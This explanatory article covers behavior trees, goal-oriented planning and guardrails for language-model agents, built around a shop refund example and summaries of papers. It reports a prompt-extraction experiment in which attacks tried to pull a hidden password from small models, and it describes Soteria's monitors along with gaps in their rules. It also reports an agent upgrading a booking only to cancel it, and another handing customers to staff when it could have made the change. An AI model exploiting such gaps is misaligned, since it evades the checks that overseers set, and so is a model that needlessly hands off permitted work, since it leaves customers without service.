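Two other techniques reduced the computation and memory the structure needed. Many behaviors depended on the same basic facts, such as whether the character was driving or had seen an enemy. The team stored these requirements as tags, which the program could compare with the character's state before running any slower test. They also stored data only for behaviors that were currently running. Isla estimated that this cut memory for 100 characters from about 192 to 25 kilobytes. However, anything a character had to remember for longer, such as when it last threw a grenade,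 had to be stored outside the tree.

### What modularity means

*BehaVerify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking behavior trees, defines modularity as the ability to reuse subtrees in different contexts, and maintainability as the ability to modify nodes without significantly affecting the tree. Both depend on how little passes between a node and its parent. The parent sends a tick and receives one of three values, whether the child is a single action or a subtree with a hundred nodes.

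In the refund tree, the shop could replace "Ask staff for approval" with a subtree that asks a supervisor, then the finance department if the supervisor doesn't reply within an hour. "Issue refund" and the other nodes would stay the same, as long as the new subtree returns Success only after an approval. Colledanchise and Ögren compare running a subtree to a function call in programming, which returns to the place that called it, and a transition in a state machine to a "goto" statement, which jumps elsewhere and doesn't return.

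Behavior trees are easier to change than state machines, but they don't make new behavior possible. Colledanchise and Ögren note that either structure can reproduce any execution of the other.

A subtree's position still affects when it runs. If the designer moved "Record 'no refund'" above Pay, every request would end without a refund, even though no node had changed internally. Isla's team relied on this in Halo 2. When a leader dies, the game temporarily adds a "flee" impulse at a particular point in the priority order of nearby characters' trees. A character getting into the player's vehicle continues, because that behavior ranks higher, while one that is fighting may flee. Isla concluded that a behavior's place in the tree matters as much to the decision as its own relevancy test.

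Shared data creates another dependency that the tree's shape doesn't show. "Issue refund" needs the order number that "Find order" stored, so a replacement for "Find order" has to store it under the same name.

### Language models as actions and conditions

*Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (Kelley, 2024) introduced Dendron, a Python library in which language models can serve as leaves of a behavior tree. A node can return only one of three values to its parent, so Dendron passes text through a blackboard, a shared store of named values that every node can read and change. An action node takes its prompt from the blackboard, runs the model and writes the output back. A later node can then speak, check or send the text.

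For conditions, Kelley used a multiple-choice method. The designer writes a question and a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" and "no". The program computes the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and picks the most probable one. A function written by the designer then maps this answer to Success or Failure. The model can't produce an unlisted answer, but unlisted synonyms can still affect the result. If the list contains "computer" and the model also assigns a high probability to "PC", less probability is left for "computer", which may then lose to a worse answer.

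Kelley built three agents with Dendron. The first is a voice chat agent that transcribes speech, generates a reply and speaks it. A condition node uses a language model to check whether the user is saying goodbye, so the agent can recognize "peace out!" or "¡Hasta luego!" without a list of farewells.

The second agent inspects bus stops and other street infrastructure for damage. One model finds objects in a picture, and another, which handles both images and text, judges whether they need maintenance. The agent was right on 94% of about 300 pictures, finding 84% of the cases that needed work and clearing 98.5% of the rest. Kelley did not test the same models without the tree, so the result shows that the arrangement works but not whether the tree improved accuracy.

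The third agent's instructions contain a password and tell the model not to reveal it. Kelley wrote six attacks, had GPT-4 produce 20 variations of each, and tried all 120 on six small models. In the tree, a condition first uses a model to check whether the user is asking for the password or the instructions. If so, a separate action handles the message, and the model that writes normal replies never receives it. The table gives the share of attacks that failed to extract the password.

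| Model | Model alone | Tree, same model as classifier | Tree, best classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 41.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Starling 7B | 71.7% | 95.8% | 100% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 23.3% | 97.5% | 55.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.5% | 100% | 95.8% |
| MixTAO | 24.2% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 80.0% | 100% | 99.2% |

The improvement is large and required no further training. Models that gave the password away when asked were often good at recognizing that somebody was asking for it. But these figures cover only attacks, so a condition that answered "yes" to every message would score 100%. Kelley tested the classifiers separately on a mix of attacks and harmless requests. Mistral 7B scored 0.54 on this test, where guessing would give about 0.5, yet no attack succeeded when it served as its own classifier, so it may have been blocking harmless messages too. Kelley does not explain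 the drop for OpenHermes with the best classifier, which is odd because the same classifier screened the same attacks for the other models.

Kelley called the results strong evidence that a tree can provide safety guarantees, which seems too strong. The tree does prevent messages classified as attacks from reaching the model that writes normal replies, but a model still does the classifying, and an attacker could target it. In so small a tree, an ordinary if-statement would have done the same job. The benefit comes from separating classification from reply writing, which a tree makes convenient.

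Robots use model conditions to check things that are hard to measure with code. In *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning* (Wake, Kanehira and colleagues, 2025), a robot cleared cups from a café table and had to empty any cup that contained liquid before throwing it away. A condition sent GPT-4o a camera image and the statement "cup contains liquid", and the model had to answer yes or no with a short reason. The robot took the right branch in eight of ten trials. In the other two, the model mistook a coffee stain in an empty cup for liquid, and the tree used that answer without checking it, so the robot tried to empty the cup.

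Smaller models may be unable to evaluate even simple conditions. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a condition node that prompted a 3-billion-parameter model each time the node ran and searched the reply for a set pattern. The developers tested the node by having the model count to four. They had trouble getting meaningful results from such a small model and soon switched to larger ones accessed online.

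### A slow model above a fast tree

A language model can also sit above the tree and choose which branches run. The tree keeps ticking while the model generates its next choice, which matters most when the environment changes quickly.

Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*, reviewed 42 papers on characters and similar agents driven by language models. Reported response times for large models running online ranged from about 2.6 to 15 seconds. At Halo 2's rate of 30 decisions a second, a character would miss between 78 and 450 decisions while waiting for a reply. In one study where replies took 15 seconds, 40% of participants complained about the delay. The most common remedy was a smaller model, used in 14 of the papers. In four papers, the system fell back on scripted behavior when the model took too long.

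The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving a character's dialogue, intentions and goals to the language model and leaving the character's real-time actions to smaller controllers. In this design, the game engine enforces rules such as how soon a character may repeat an attack. According to Mian and colleagues, few researchers have tried this with trees or state machines. One example in their review is the mystery game Killer on Board, in which a behavior tree switches the characters between states and a small model running on the player's computer writes their dialogue. The model doesn't choose branches, so a slow or strange reply affects only what a character says.

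Robotics researchers have gone further in letting a model choose which nodes to run. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models*, Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o interpret typed commands for a drone and a four-legged robot and activate matching nodes in a tree. The model took between 1.7 and more than 10 seconds to interpret a command, while passing its choice to the right module took a millisecond or less in 13 of 20 test cases. Across all 20 cases, each run ten times, the system scored about 94% on average. Commands to turn or move did worst, partly because users often left out details such as the speed, and the model then asked for them or assumed a default.

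*BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) separates the two layers most clearly. The language model chooses a skill, such as navigating to an object or photographing it, and fills in the details. Developers wrote each skill in advance as a tree. Before a skill starts, the program checks its preconditions, for example that the robot knows where the target is. While the skill runs, the program checks further conditions, called guards, on every tick to decide whether it may continue. The guards are enforced constraints because the model can't edit them or switch them off.

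If a guard fails, the tree stops the skill without waiting for the model and returns the reason. In one test, the program blocked a button press because the robot had not looked around first. The model then had the robot survey the area and tried again. When the battery was at a simulated 9%, the program blocked navigation, and the model reported the problem and gave up the task.

Hübel and colleagues measured how much time this division saves. In nine interventions on a moving robot, the tree brought the commanded speed to zero in a median of 19 milliseconds. When the robot went on to another action, the model chose it 3.2 to 3.9 seconds after the intervention. A robot that had to wait for the model would have kept moving for most of that time. The 19 milliseconds cover only the command, and the robot itself takes longer to stop.

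They also compared BT-Agent with ReAct and with a version that acts without reasoning first, on 161 simulated tasks such as finding and photographing objects. With a model of 4 billion parameters, BT-Agent completed 51.6% of the tasks, and the better of the other two methods completed 41.4%. The lead was 5 percentage points at 9 billion parameters, and at 27 billion BT-Agent and ReAct tied at 62.9%. All three methods used the same skills and checks, so these differences come from how the model communicates with the tree and don't measure the value of the guards. When the model was told only that a skill had failed, and not why, BT-Agent's success rate fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. A tree can supply the reason without extra work, since running it already identifies which leaf failed.

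The refund agent could use the same design. The model would read each message and choose between branches for refunds, exchanges and general questions, while code kept checking for withdrawals and approvals. The model could choose the wrong branch, but it couldn't issue an unapproved refund from any of them. A developer would still have to write any new branches, and Hübel and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for new robot skills.

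### When a model answers the same condition on every tick

The layered designs keep the model out of the tests that run on every tick. Putting it into those tests causes problems because a model call takes time, whereas a condition never returns Running under the standard definition, and formal treatments such as *BehaVerify* assume that every node returns instantly.

Suppose the shop refunds only faulty goods, and "Order eligible?" calls a model to judge whether the customer's message describes a fault. Staff take four hours to approve the refund, and the program ticks the tree once a minute. The condition comes before Authorize in the sequence, so the program calls the model 240 times with the same question about the same message. At a game's 30 ticks a second, 240 calls would take eight seconds.

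Language model calls cost money and slow the tree down. If each call takes three seconds and the tree waits for it, no later node can run during that time. That includes a check for whether the customer has withdrawn the request, unless the designer placed it before the call.

The repeated answers can also differ. If each has an independent 1% chance of being a wrong "no", a valid request that waits 240 ticks has a 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91%, chance of getting at least one. A single wrong "no" makes Pay fail, so the agent records that no refund is due and the customer receives a rejection.

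Real errors are not independent, because a model that receives the same text usually gives the same answer. The true figure should therefore be lower, and a mistake is more likely to persist than to come and go. But Mian and colleagues point out that small changes in context can alter the output even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. A prompt changes on every tick if it includes the time, a growing history or a camera image.

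When no single answer ends the task, the agent can flip between branches. If a model outputs "yes" with probability *q* on each tick, independently of the last, two successive answers differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). For *q* = 0.9 this is 18%, or on average more than five changes a second at 30 ticks a second. Isla was determined to avoid this dithering, and *AI Agent Systems* also warns that random variation in a model's output can make characters oscillate.

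### Asking the model less often

The most direct remedy is to run the call asynchronously. A node starts the call, returns Running and checks on later ticks whether the reply has arrived. Dendron's nodes can return Running. A condition can't, so the designer puts the call in an action that writes the answer to the blackboard, and a simple condition reads it from there. Nodes earlier in the tree keep working while the call is pending. But the answer is based on the situation at the start of the call, so a soldier may charge at a player who left three seconds ago.

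Returning Running also delays the later nodes in a sequence or fallback, so a character may stand still while it waits. A parallel node can give it something else to do, such as taking cover, but only if the model call runs in the background. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (2024) notes that Py Trees, a widely used Python library, doesn't run the children of a parallel node simultaneously. A child that blocks while it waits for a model will therefore delay the others.

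Asynchronous calls alone don't stop the program from calling the model again after it has an answer. To prevent repeat calls, designers can use a sequence or fallback with memory, which skips children that have already finished until the whole node succeeds or fails. If the designer gives Pay a memory, the model judges the customer's message once instead of 240 times. But the tree also stops rechecking the other conditions it has passed, so the shop may still pay if the bank reverses the charge in the second hour. Colledanchise and Ögren consider trees that never recheck anything to be of limited use, because reactivity is one of the main strengths of the design. It makes more sense to give memory only to a small subtree around the model's judgement and keep the conditions that take little compute outside it.

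*From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) limits repetition in another way, by checking results only once after each action. When a kitchen robot finishes an action, a model compares images from before and after to judge whether it worked, for example whether the strawberry is in the blender. If the model judges that it didn't, a decorator allows up to three attempts before the robot informs staff. This caps the number of calls at three per step, but the robot won't detect a strawberry that falls out later. A wrong "no" also makes the robot repeat an action that had worked. In the refund tree, retrying Issue refund this way could pay the customer twice.

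A cache stores the model's last answer, and the program calls the model again only when the input changes. For the refund agent, the input is the customer's message, so the program would call the model once per message. Kelley's chat agent has a similar check before it generates a reply, a condition that succeeds only if the user has said something new. Its test for farewells has no such condition, so in the tree as Kelley describes it, the model would judge the same sentence again on later ticks. Halo 2 also avoided needless tests by adding the "flee" impulse to a character's tree only when somebody had died and removing it after a second or two.

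A cache requires the designer to know which inputs matter. If the customer sends a photograph that shows the fault, and the cache checks only text, the agent keeps using the old answer. Camera images change constantly, so a cache that checked them would never reuse an answer. For these, the designer can instead let answers expire after a fixed time. An expiry time of ten minutes would cut the 240 calls to 24, but the agent could act on an answer up to ten minutes out of date.

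Flipping has a remedy older than language models. Isla mentions that systems with numerical relevancy gave the previous winner a bonus, so a rival had to be clearly better to replace it. A condition like Dendron's, which computes probabilities, could similarly switch to "yes" only above 80% and back to "no" only below 20%. This steadies the agent but does not reduce cost or delay, and the agent will ignore real changes that leave the model unsure.

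All of these remedies make some tests less reactive, so it matters which ones. BT-Agent keeps its guards fast by writing them in code, which restricts them to things that code can measure, such as battery level or elapsed time, and excludes whether a customer has changed their mind. The refund agent can still get most of the benefit of fast guards if the model judges each new message once and writes the result to the shop's records, while the tree rechecks the records on every tick. A withdrawal then takes effect as soon as the model has recognized it. If the model misreads the message, the tree will keep using the wrong record until the customer writes again or a member of staff looks at the case.

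## Goal-oriented action planning, and language models that choose the goals

State machines fix the order of steps in advance through transitions, and behavior trees do so through the arrangement of branches. In goal-oriented action planning (GOAP), the designer instead describes each action separately by its preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and its effects, which it should make true. At run time, a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. New rules are easy to add because there are no transitions to edit. But nobody has read each plan beforehand, and the planner can return any sequence the descriptions allow, including one the designer would have forbidden.

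### How planning worked in F.E.A.R.

GOAP is based on STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), a planning system from 1970. A STRIPS planner starts from a world state, which assigns values to a set of variables, and a goal, which gives the desired values of some of them. An action can run if the world state meets its preconditions, and it then changes the state by deleting one list of facts and adding another. For F.E.A.R., Orkin replaced both lists with an array that has one slot per variable, so a new value overwrites the old one. Orkin's *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* (2005) lists 36 actions and 17 variables, such as whether the character's weapon is loaded and whether its target is dead.

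Some facts take too much computation to keep up to date, so an action can also have a precondition written as code. For example, a soldier could flee only if there was a safe route, and the game looked for one only when the planner reached that action.

Each action has a cost, and the planner uses A\*, an algorithm that games commonly use to find routes across a map. In planning, world states replace locations, and actions replace the steps between them. A\* always extends the partial plan with the lowest *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the total cost of its actions so far and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost. Orkin used the number of unsatisfied conditions as *h*.

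Orkin gives the example of a soldier whose goal is to kill a target. The soldier can attack from where he stands, or go to cover and attack from there. If every action costs 1, the plan with cover costs 2, so the soldier attacks in the open. Orkin raised the cost of the general attack to 5, and soldiers then used cover whenever they could. They still attacked in the open if there was no cover, because a higher cost makes an action less preferred but doesn't forbid it.

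The game's three-state machine carries out the plan. Goto moves the character to a destination, Animate plays an animation, and UseSmartObject plays an animation that the game's database specifies. Each action in the plan sets the state and its details. For instance, reloading and dodging both use Animate, but with different animations.

The character drops its plan if the plan becomes invalid or another goal becomes more important. In one of Orkin's examples, a soldier runs at the player, who slams an office door and holds it shut. The soldier makes a new plan to kick the door. When this fails too, the game records that the door is blocked, and the soldier runs around the building and dives through a window.

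### Three benefits and several limits

One of the three benefits Orkin claimed for planning is that it separates goals from actions. He gave a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier fired a gun and the assassin lunged from a wall. The rat had no way to attack, so the planner found no plan for killing and the rat kept patrolling. Late in development, the team built a flying drone by combining a ghost's actions for moving through the air with a soldier's actions for using weapons.

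The second benefit is that developers can build complex behavior from simple layers. Soldiers already had the goal of killing the enemy, so the team added hand-to-hand fighting with a single new action. Orkin's earlier team had to revisit every goal to add the rule about turning on lights. With planning, that rule would have needed one new action and one new precondition on Goto. The third benefit is that characters can solve problems during play, as with the blocked door.

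Orkin based these claims on his team's experience, not on a controlled comparison. He also wrote that older techniques could have produced any single behavior in F.E.A.R., and that the hard part was combining all the behaviors.

Orkin's design had several limits. A soldier could carry several weapons and face several enemies, but the world state had only one slot for each, so separate systems chose which weapon and enemy the planner would consider. Preconditions could be joined only by "and". The planner also had no scheduler, so if two actions could run in either order, it might have a soldier run to his target before drawing his weapon. Orkin could prevent this only by adding stricter preconditions, which made actions harder to reuse.

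The planner controlled individual soldiers. A separate system gave squads four simple behaviors, such as advancing while one member fired to keep the player's head down. Orkin wrote that the game had no complex squad behaviors, though players also saw flanking and retreats. A soldier who went around a wall to reach the nearest cover might appear at the player's side, which looked like flanking. The last survivor of a squad called for reinforcements. The game had no way to send any, but players assumed that the next enemies they met were the ones he had called. This kind of illusion is fine in a game, but a refund agent has to actually obtain approval.

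### The refund agent as a planning problem

Suppose the shop starts without an approval rule. The world state has four variables, all false at first, and the goal is for "Customer notified" to be true.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Find order | None | Order found | 1 |
| Check eligibility | Order found | Eligibility confirmed | 1 |
| Issue refund | Order found, Eligibility confirmed | Refund issued | 1 |
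| Notify customer | Refund issued | Customer notified | 1 |

In *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games*, Orkin recommends searching backward from the goal because a forward search tries many irrelevant actions. A backward search looks for an action that satisfies an open condition, places that action at the front of the plan, and adds its preconditions to the open conditions.

| Action placed at the front | Conditions still open | *g* | *h* | *f* |
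|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None yet | Customer notified | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Notify customer | Refund issued | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Issue refund | Order found, Eligibility confirmed | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Check eligibility | Order found | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Find order | None | 4 | 0 | 4 |

After adding Issue refund, the planner could also have added Find order at the front of the plan, again with *f* = 4. That would leave "Eligibility confirmed" open. Adding Check eligibility to satisfy it would reopen "Order found" and raise *f* to 5, so A\* returns the plan in the table. Read from the bottom up, that plan is to find the order, check eligibility, issue the refund and notify the customer.

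This plan is certain to have the lowest cost because *h* never exceeds the true remaining cost. That holds because every action has a cost of at least 1 and satisfies only one condition. If an action with a cost of 1 satisfied two conditions, Orkin's estimate could be too high and A\* might miss the lowest-cost plan.

The planner assumes that every action will have its declared effect, but a real eligibility check can fail. The program then records that the order isn't eligible, and no plan reaches the goal. Like the rat, the agent falls back on a lower-priority goal, which is to tell the customer that no refund is due.

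Now the shop decides that refunds above $100 need approval from staff. The designer adds the precondition "Authorized" to Issue refund, and two actions that can satisfy it:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Check amount | Order found | Authorized | 1 |
| Get approval | Order found, Eligibility confirmed | Authorized | 5 |

Check amount succeeds only if the amount in the shop's records is within the limit. The lowest-cost plan now includes this action and has a total cost of 5. If the order is for $400, Check amount fails and the planner searches again from the current state. The order has already been found and its eligibility confirmed, so the new plan is to get approval, issue the refund and notify the customer, at a cost of 7. The designer added the rule without editing any transitions, whereas the state machine requires a new state, two transitions out of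 it, and a split in the transition from the eligibility check to the refund.

The "Get approval" action needs "Eligibility confirmed" for the same reason that Orkin needed stricter preconditions. Without it, a plan that asked staff before checking eligibility would have the same total action cost, and staff could spend time on refunds that the shop doesn't owe.

Each variable here also has only one slot, so if a customer wants refunds for two orders, the planner can handle only one at a time. If the program moves on to the second order without resetting "Eligibility confirmed", the planner will skip the eligibility check because the world state still contains the answer for the first order.

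### When a precondition is missing

If the designer forgets to list "Eligibility confirmed" as a precondition of Issue refund, the planner finds the order, checks the amount, issues the refund and notifies the customer. This plan has a total cost of 4, compared with 5 for the plan the designer intended. The planner has worked correctly, since every listed precondition holds and no plan has a lower cost, but the shop now pays small refunds to anyone with an order.

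This mistake is easy to miss in testing. The Get approval action still requires eligibility, so a tester who tries a $400 refund will see the agent check eligibility. Changing the action costs doesn't help. A higher cost for Issue refund would add the same amount to the cost of every plan that pays the customer, and even a zero-cost eligibility check would never lower a plan's total cost.

In the state machine, the designer could make the same mistake only by writing a transition that leads to Issue refund without an eligibility check, and a reviewer could see that transition in the table. In GOAP, the designer makes the mistake by leaving a precondition off a list. Orkin wrote that GOAP provides "the guarantee of valid plans", because preconditions stop a character from firing a weapon that it hasn't drawn, but the guarantee covers only the preconditions that somebody wrote down.

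In F.E.A.R., the planner produced a valid but harmless plan that the developers had not anticipated. Orkin was surprised to see characters turn their heads to watch grenades land at a safe distance. Their goal was to escape danger, but the actions for running away and flinching applied only inside the blast radius. The planner instead chose the action of looking at a disturbance, which the team had written for noises but declared as a way to deal with any disturbance. Orkin welcomed this as added depth, but letting a planner use any action declared to meet its goal is a risk in a system that pays out money.

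### Embabel, a GOAP framework for language model agents

Developers can now use this design without writing a planner. InfoQ's *Embabel Agent Framework Reaches 1.0* (2026) describes a framework for the Java platform co-created by Rod Johnson, creator of the widely used Spring framework. The developer defines goals and actions, and a GOAP planner arranges the actions at run time and can plan again if a tool call fails or new information arrives. InfoQ contrasts this with LangGraph, in which the developer defines the graph of steps and routes beforehand. Embabel also lets developers combine planning with explicit state machines. A Google tutorial shows how to build a GOAP agent with LangChain4j, another Java framework.

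The planner in Embabel is ordinary code, and language models run inside individual actions. A developer can assign a strong model to a difficult action and a cheap one to a routine action. According to *Rod Johnson Is Back* (2026), the world state consists of the typed objects the agent has produced so far. An action's preconditions are the types it takes as input, and its effects are the types it returns.

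In the refund agent, Issue refund could require an object of type EligibleOrder, which only Check eligibility produces. If a developer lets Issue refund accept any Order, the precondition is missing again. The type also shows only that some action produced the object, not how. If a model fills in the EligibleOrder after reading the customer's message, the eligibility rule is only a prompted constraint.

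### A model picks the goal and a planner finds the steps

A language model can also choose what the planner should aim for. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner*, built such a system for characters in a simulation that trains firefighters. Their test scene has a burning car with a man called Peter inside, a fire extinguisher and a safe zone. The system works in a cycle:

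1. Code reads the state of the simulation and lists the goals that are currently possible, such as saving Peter or putting out the fire.
2. If the character has perceived something new, a language model reads its role and memories and picks a goal from the numbered list.
3. If the goal or the situation has changed, the classical planner Fast Downward finds a sequence of actions.
4. The character carries out the next action.

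The program calls the model only after a new perception, which avoids the heavy computation of calling a model repeatedly inside a behavior tree. The model, a version of Mistral small enough for a mid-range home computer, answered in about half a second.

Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir tried five roles in nine scenarios, with one to four characters. They judged the behavior plausible, but reported no success rates and no comparison with another method. The description of a character's priorities did not fully control its choices. A firefighter told to put saving people first always did so, but one told to put the fire first sometimes rescued a person instead. An ordinary bystander stayed out of danger only after its role description was made long and strict.

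The description is a prompted constraint, while the list of goals and the rules for each action are enforced. A character might choose the wrong goal, but it can't use an extinguisher it isn't carrying. Likewise, a refund agent that chose the wrong goal still couldn't skip the approval precondition.

Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir hoped characters would cope with situations their developers hadn't anticipated. Their system only partly achieves this, because a developer still writes the kinds of goals and every action by hand. The model can weigh a new combination of fires and people, but it can't choose a goal that the code doesn't list.

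### A model translates the request

The model can write the planning problem itself instead of picking a goal from a list. Most planners accept the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which uses two files. The domain file defines the types of objects, the variables and the actions. The problem file gives the objects, starting state and goal of one task.

*SokoBench* (2026) tests this arrangement on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in a warehouse. People wrote and checked the domain file, and the model wrote only the problem file. A parser checked whether the problem file was well formed and returned the result to the model, and a classical planner then solved the problem. After three failed attempts, the agent reported that it couldn't find a solution. The arrangement was considerably slower than letting the model reason about the puzzle on its own.

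A parser can't detect whether a well-formed file describes the wrong problem. If the model gives the wrong order number, the planner will produce a valid plan to refund the wrong order. If the model also writes the starting state, it can mark eligibility as already confirmed, and the planner will leave out the check. It is safer to have the model write only the goal and have code fill in the starting state from the shop's records.

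According to the survey *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025), even minor modeling errors can also make planning fail completely. Finding no plan is safer than finding one for the wrong problem, because the program can detect the failure and pass the case to staff.

### A model proposes a plan and a checker tests it

In another arrangement, the language model writes a plan, a program checks it and reports any errors, and the model tries again. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) traces this arrangement to the LLM-Modulo framework, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper whose title began "LLMs Can't Plan". They treated a language model as an approximate source of knowledge whose proposals need external checks.

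A checker for this loop is simple to specify. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026), which uses up to five rounds of correction, calls a plan feasible if every action's preconditions are met and the sequence leads from the starting state to the goal. Checking a plan takes one pass through its actions, while finding one may require searching a huge number of possibilities.

Newer language models can plan, although the claim that they can't was reasonable for earlier models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models, without any tools, on 360 newly created tasks in eight planning domains. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best classical planner solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps.

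Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, while GPT-5 fell to 152. Gemini often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, so earlier exposure may have helped it there. But in the four it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with the original names.

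Despite these results, a language model's plans still need to be checked. Corrêa and colleagues tested every plan with a validation program and discarded the invalid ones, because a language model doesn't guarantee valid plans. Classical planners also still use far less computation, often solving a task in seconds on one processor core.

However, such a checker tests a plan only against the declared actions. If Issue refund lacks its eligibility precondition, the checker will approve the same unwanted plan that the planner found. An omission like this is harder to notice when a model writes the formal description. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), for example, a model translates the plan into a form that a verification program can read and also writes the property to check, so an error in either translation can make the verdict wrong.

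### Soteria

In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes plans. The system checks each plan before the agent starts and each tool call just before it runs.

The rules come in two forms. A tool contract gives the precondition and postcondition of a single tool, for instance that a payment must be positive and that the tool returns a confirmation number. A policy specification is a logical formula about the whole sequence of calls. The shop's eligibility rule would look like this:

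∀ *r* : Issue refund. ∃ *c* : Check eligibility. *c* ≺ *r* ∧ *c*.order = *r*.order ∧ *c*.result = true

The formula requires every refund to follow a successful eligibility check on the same order. It compares the order numbers, so a check on a customer's first order can't justify a refund for the second, whereas a single true-or-false variable couldn't distinguish the two orders.

A language model drafts the contracts and formulas from the written policy and the tool descriptions. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correcting the draft and adding missing rules. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 formulas across the three benchmarks.

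When a request arrives, a model writes a plan as a small state machine whose transitions have conditions. To keep the plan short, it can call sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling a booking, which the system has verified beforehand. A program verifier called Dafny then checks three things:

- Every tool call meets its contract.
- The plan can't get stuck before it reaches an end state.
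- Every path through the plan satisfies every policy formula.

In one example from He and colleagues, a plan cancels an airline reservation made within the past 24 hours but never checks whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool, and the model gets an error message to help it repair the plan. After eight retries, the system continues with the best partly verified plan.

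A language model carries out the plan, but in the normal mode it may depart from it. The run-time monitor therefore checks each proposed call together with the earlier calls, and blocks it if the extended sequence would break a formula. The model can then consult the plan for another way forward. A stricter mode allows only the calls the plan lists at that point.

Blocking can't enforce rules about what the agent must do later, such as reading a file back after writing it. For these rules, the verifier checks that every path contains the later step, and the monitor checks again at the end of the task.

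### What Soteria achieved

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 from airline customer service, 114 from retail customer service, and 43 from Toolathlon, a set of long tasks involving files, documents and other tools. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three existing guardrail systems. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any formula. The table gives the best success rate among the four alternatives, followed by Soteria's.

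| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Averaged over the 12 comparisons, Soteria's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. It had no violations, while every alternative had some in every comparison.

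Much of the 1.7-fold difference comes from counting rule-breaking runs as failures. If every completed task counts, whether or not the agent broke a rule, Soteria's average is about 1.2 times that of the best alternative. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks without guardrails and 18.6% with Soteria. But on the retail tasks, it completed 53.5% without guardrails and 90.4% with Soteria. Without a plan, Opus often looked up everything it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change. The plan specified which change to make and when.

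He et al. also added the parts of Soteria one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan gave 44% success and 13 violations. Verifying the plan gave 46% and 10, and adding sub-plans gave 50% and 12. The monitor then raised success to 60% and removed all the violations. With Gemini 3 Flash, verification left success at 32%, and the monitor later raised it from 38% to 62%. They did not test the monitor without a plan, so it's unclear how much the verified plan helps once the monitor is in place.

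The result was weaker in a repeated test, which ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and allowed three retries instead of eight. Soteria succeeded on 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec, a monitor without a plan, on 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria again had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

In the customer service tasks, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the unguarded agent, because it made a new plan each time the customer wrote. It was cheaper than the unguarded agent on Toolathlon, where each task needed only one plan.

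### What "no violations" means

He and colleagues counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces. If the monitor blocks every call that would break a formula, the count should be zero, except for violations of rules about later steps. The result is useful for showing that the enforcement works, but it can't show whether the formulas match the airline's policy, which depends on the model that drafted them and the people who corrected the draft.

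Some mistakes got past the first review, and He and colleagues report correcting wrongly encoded formulas and adding missing ones while auditing the results. They checked only rules that a program can enforce on the record of tool calls, which leaves out, for example, whether the agent explained a refund honestly.

The final formulas still seem to have gaps, at least as printed in the paper. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula accepts either amount, and another requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent could therefore pay a family of four $400 for a delay, twice what the policy allows, without a recorded violation.

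Another gap closely resembles the refund agent's missing precondition. The airline lets passengers cancel business class bookings and lets basic economy passengers change cabin. In one test, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class in order to cancel it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But their printed formulas appear to allow it, as long as the agent looks up the reservation again after the upgrade and confirms that the passenger hasn't flown. Soteria would then count the run as free of violations.

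People also make such mistakes without a model. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original version, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. That count doesn't apply directly to the results of He and colleagues, who used a later version. A model makes drafting faster, but the reviewer still has to notice what is missing from a plausible list of rules.

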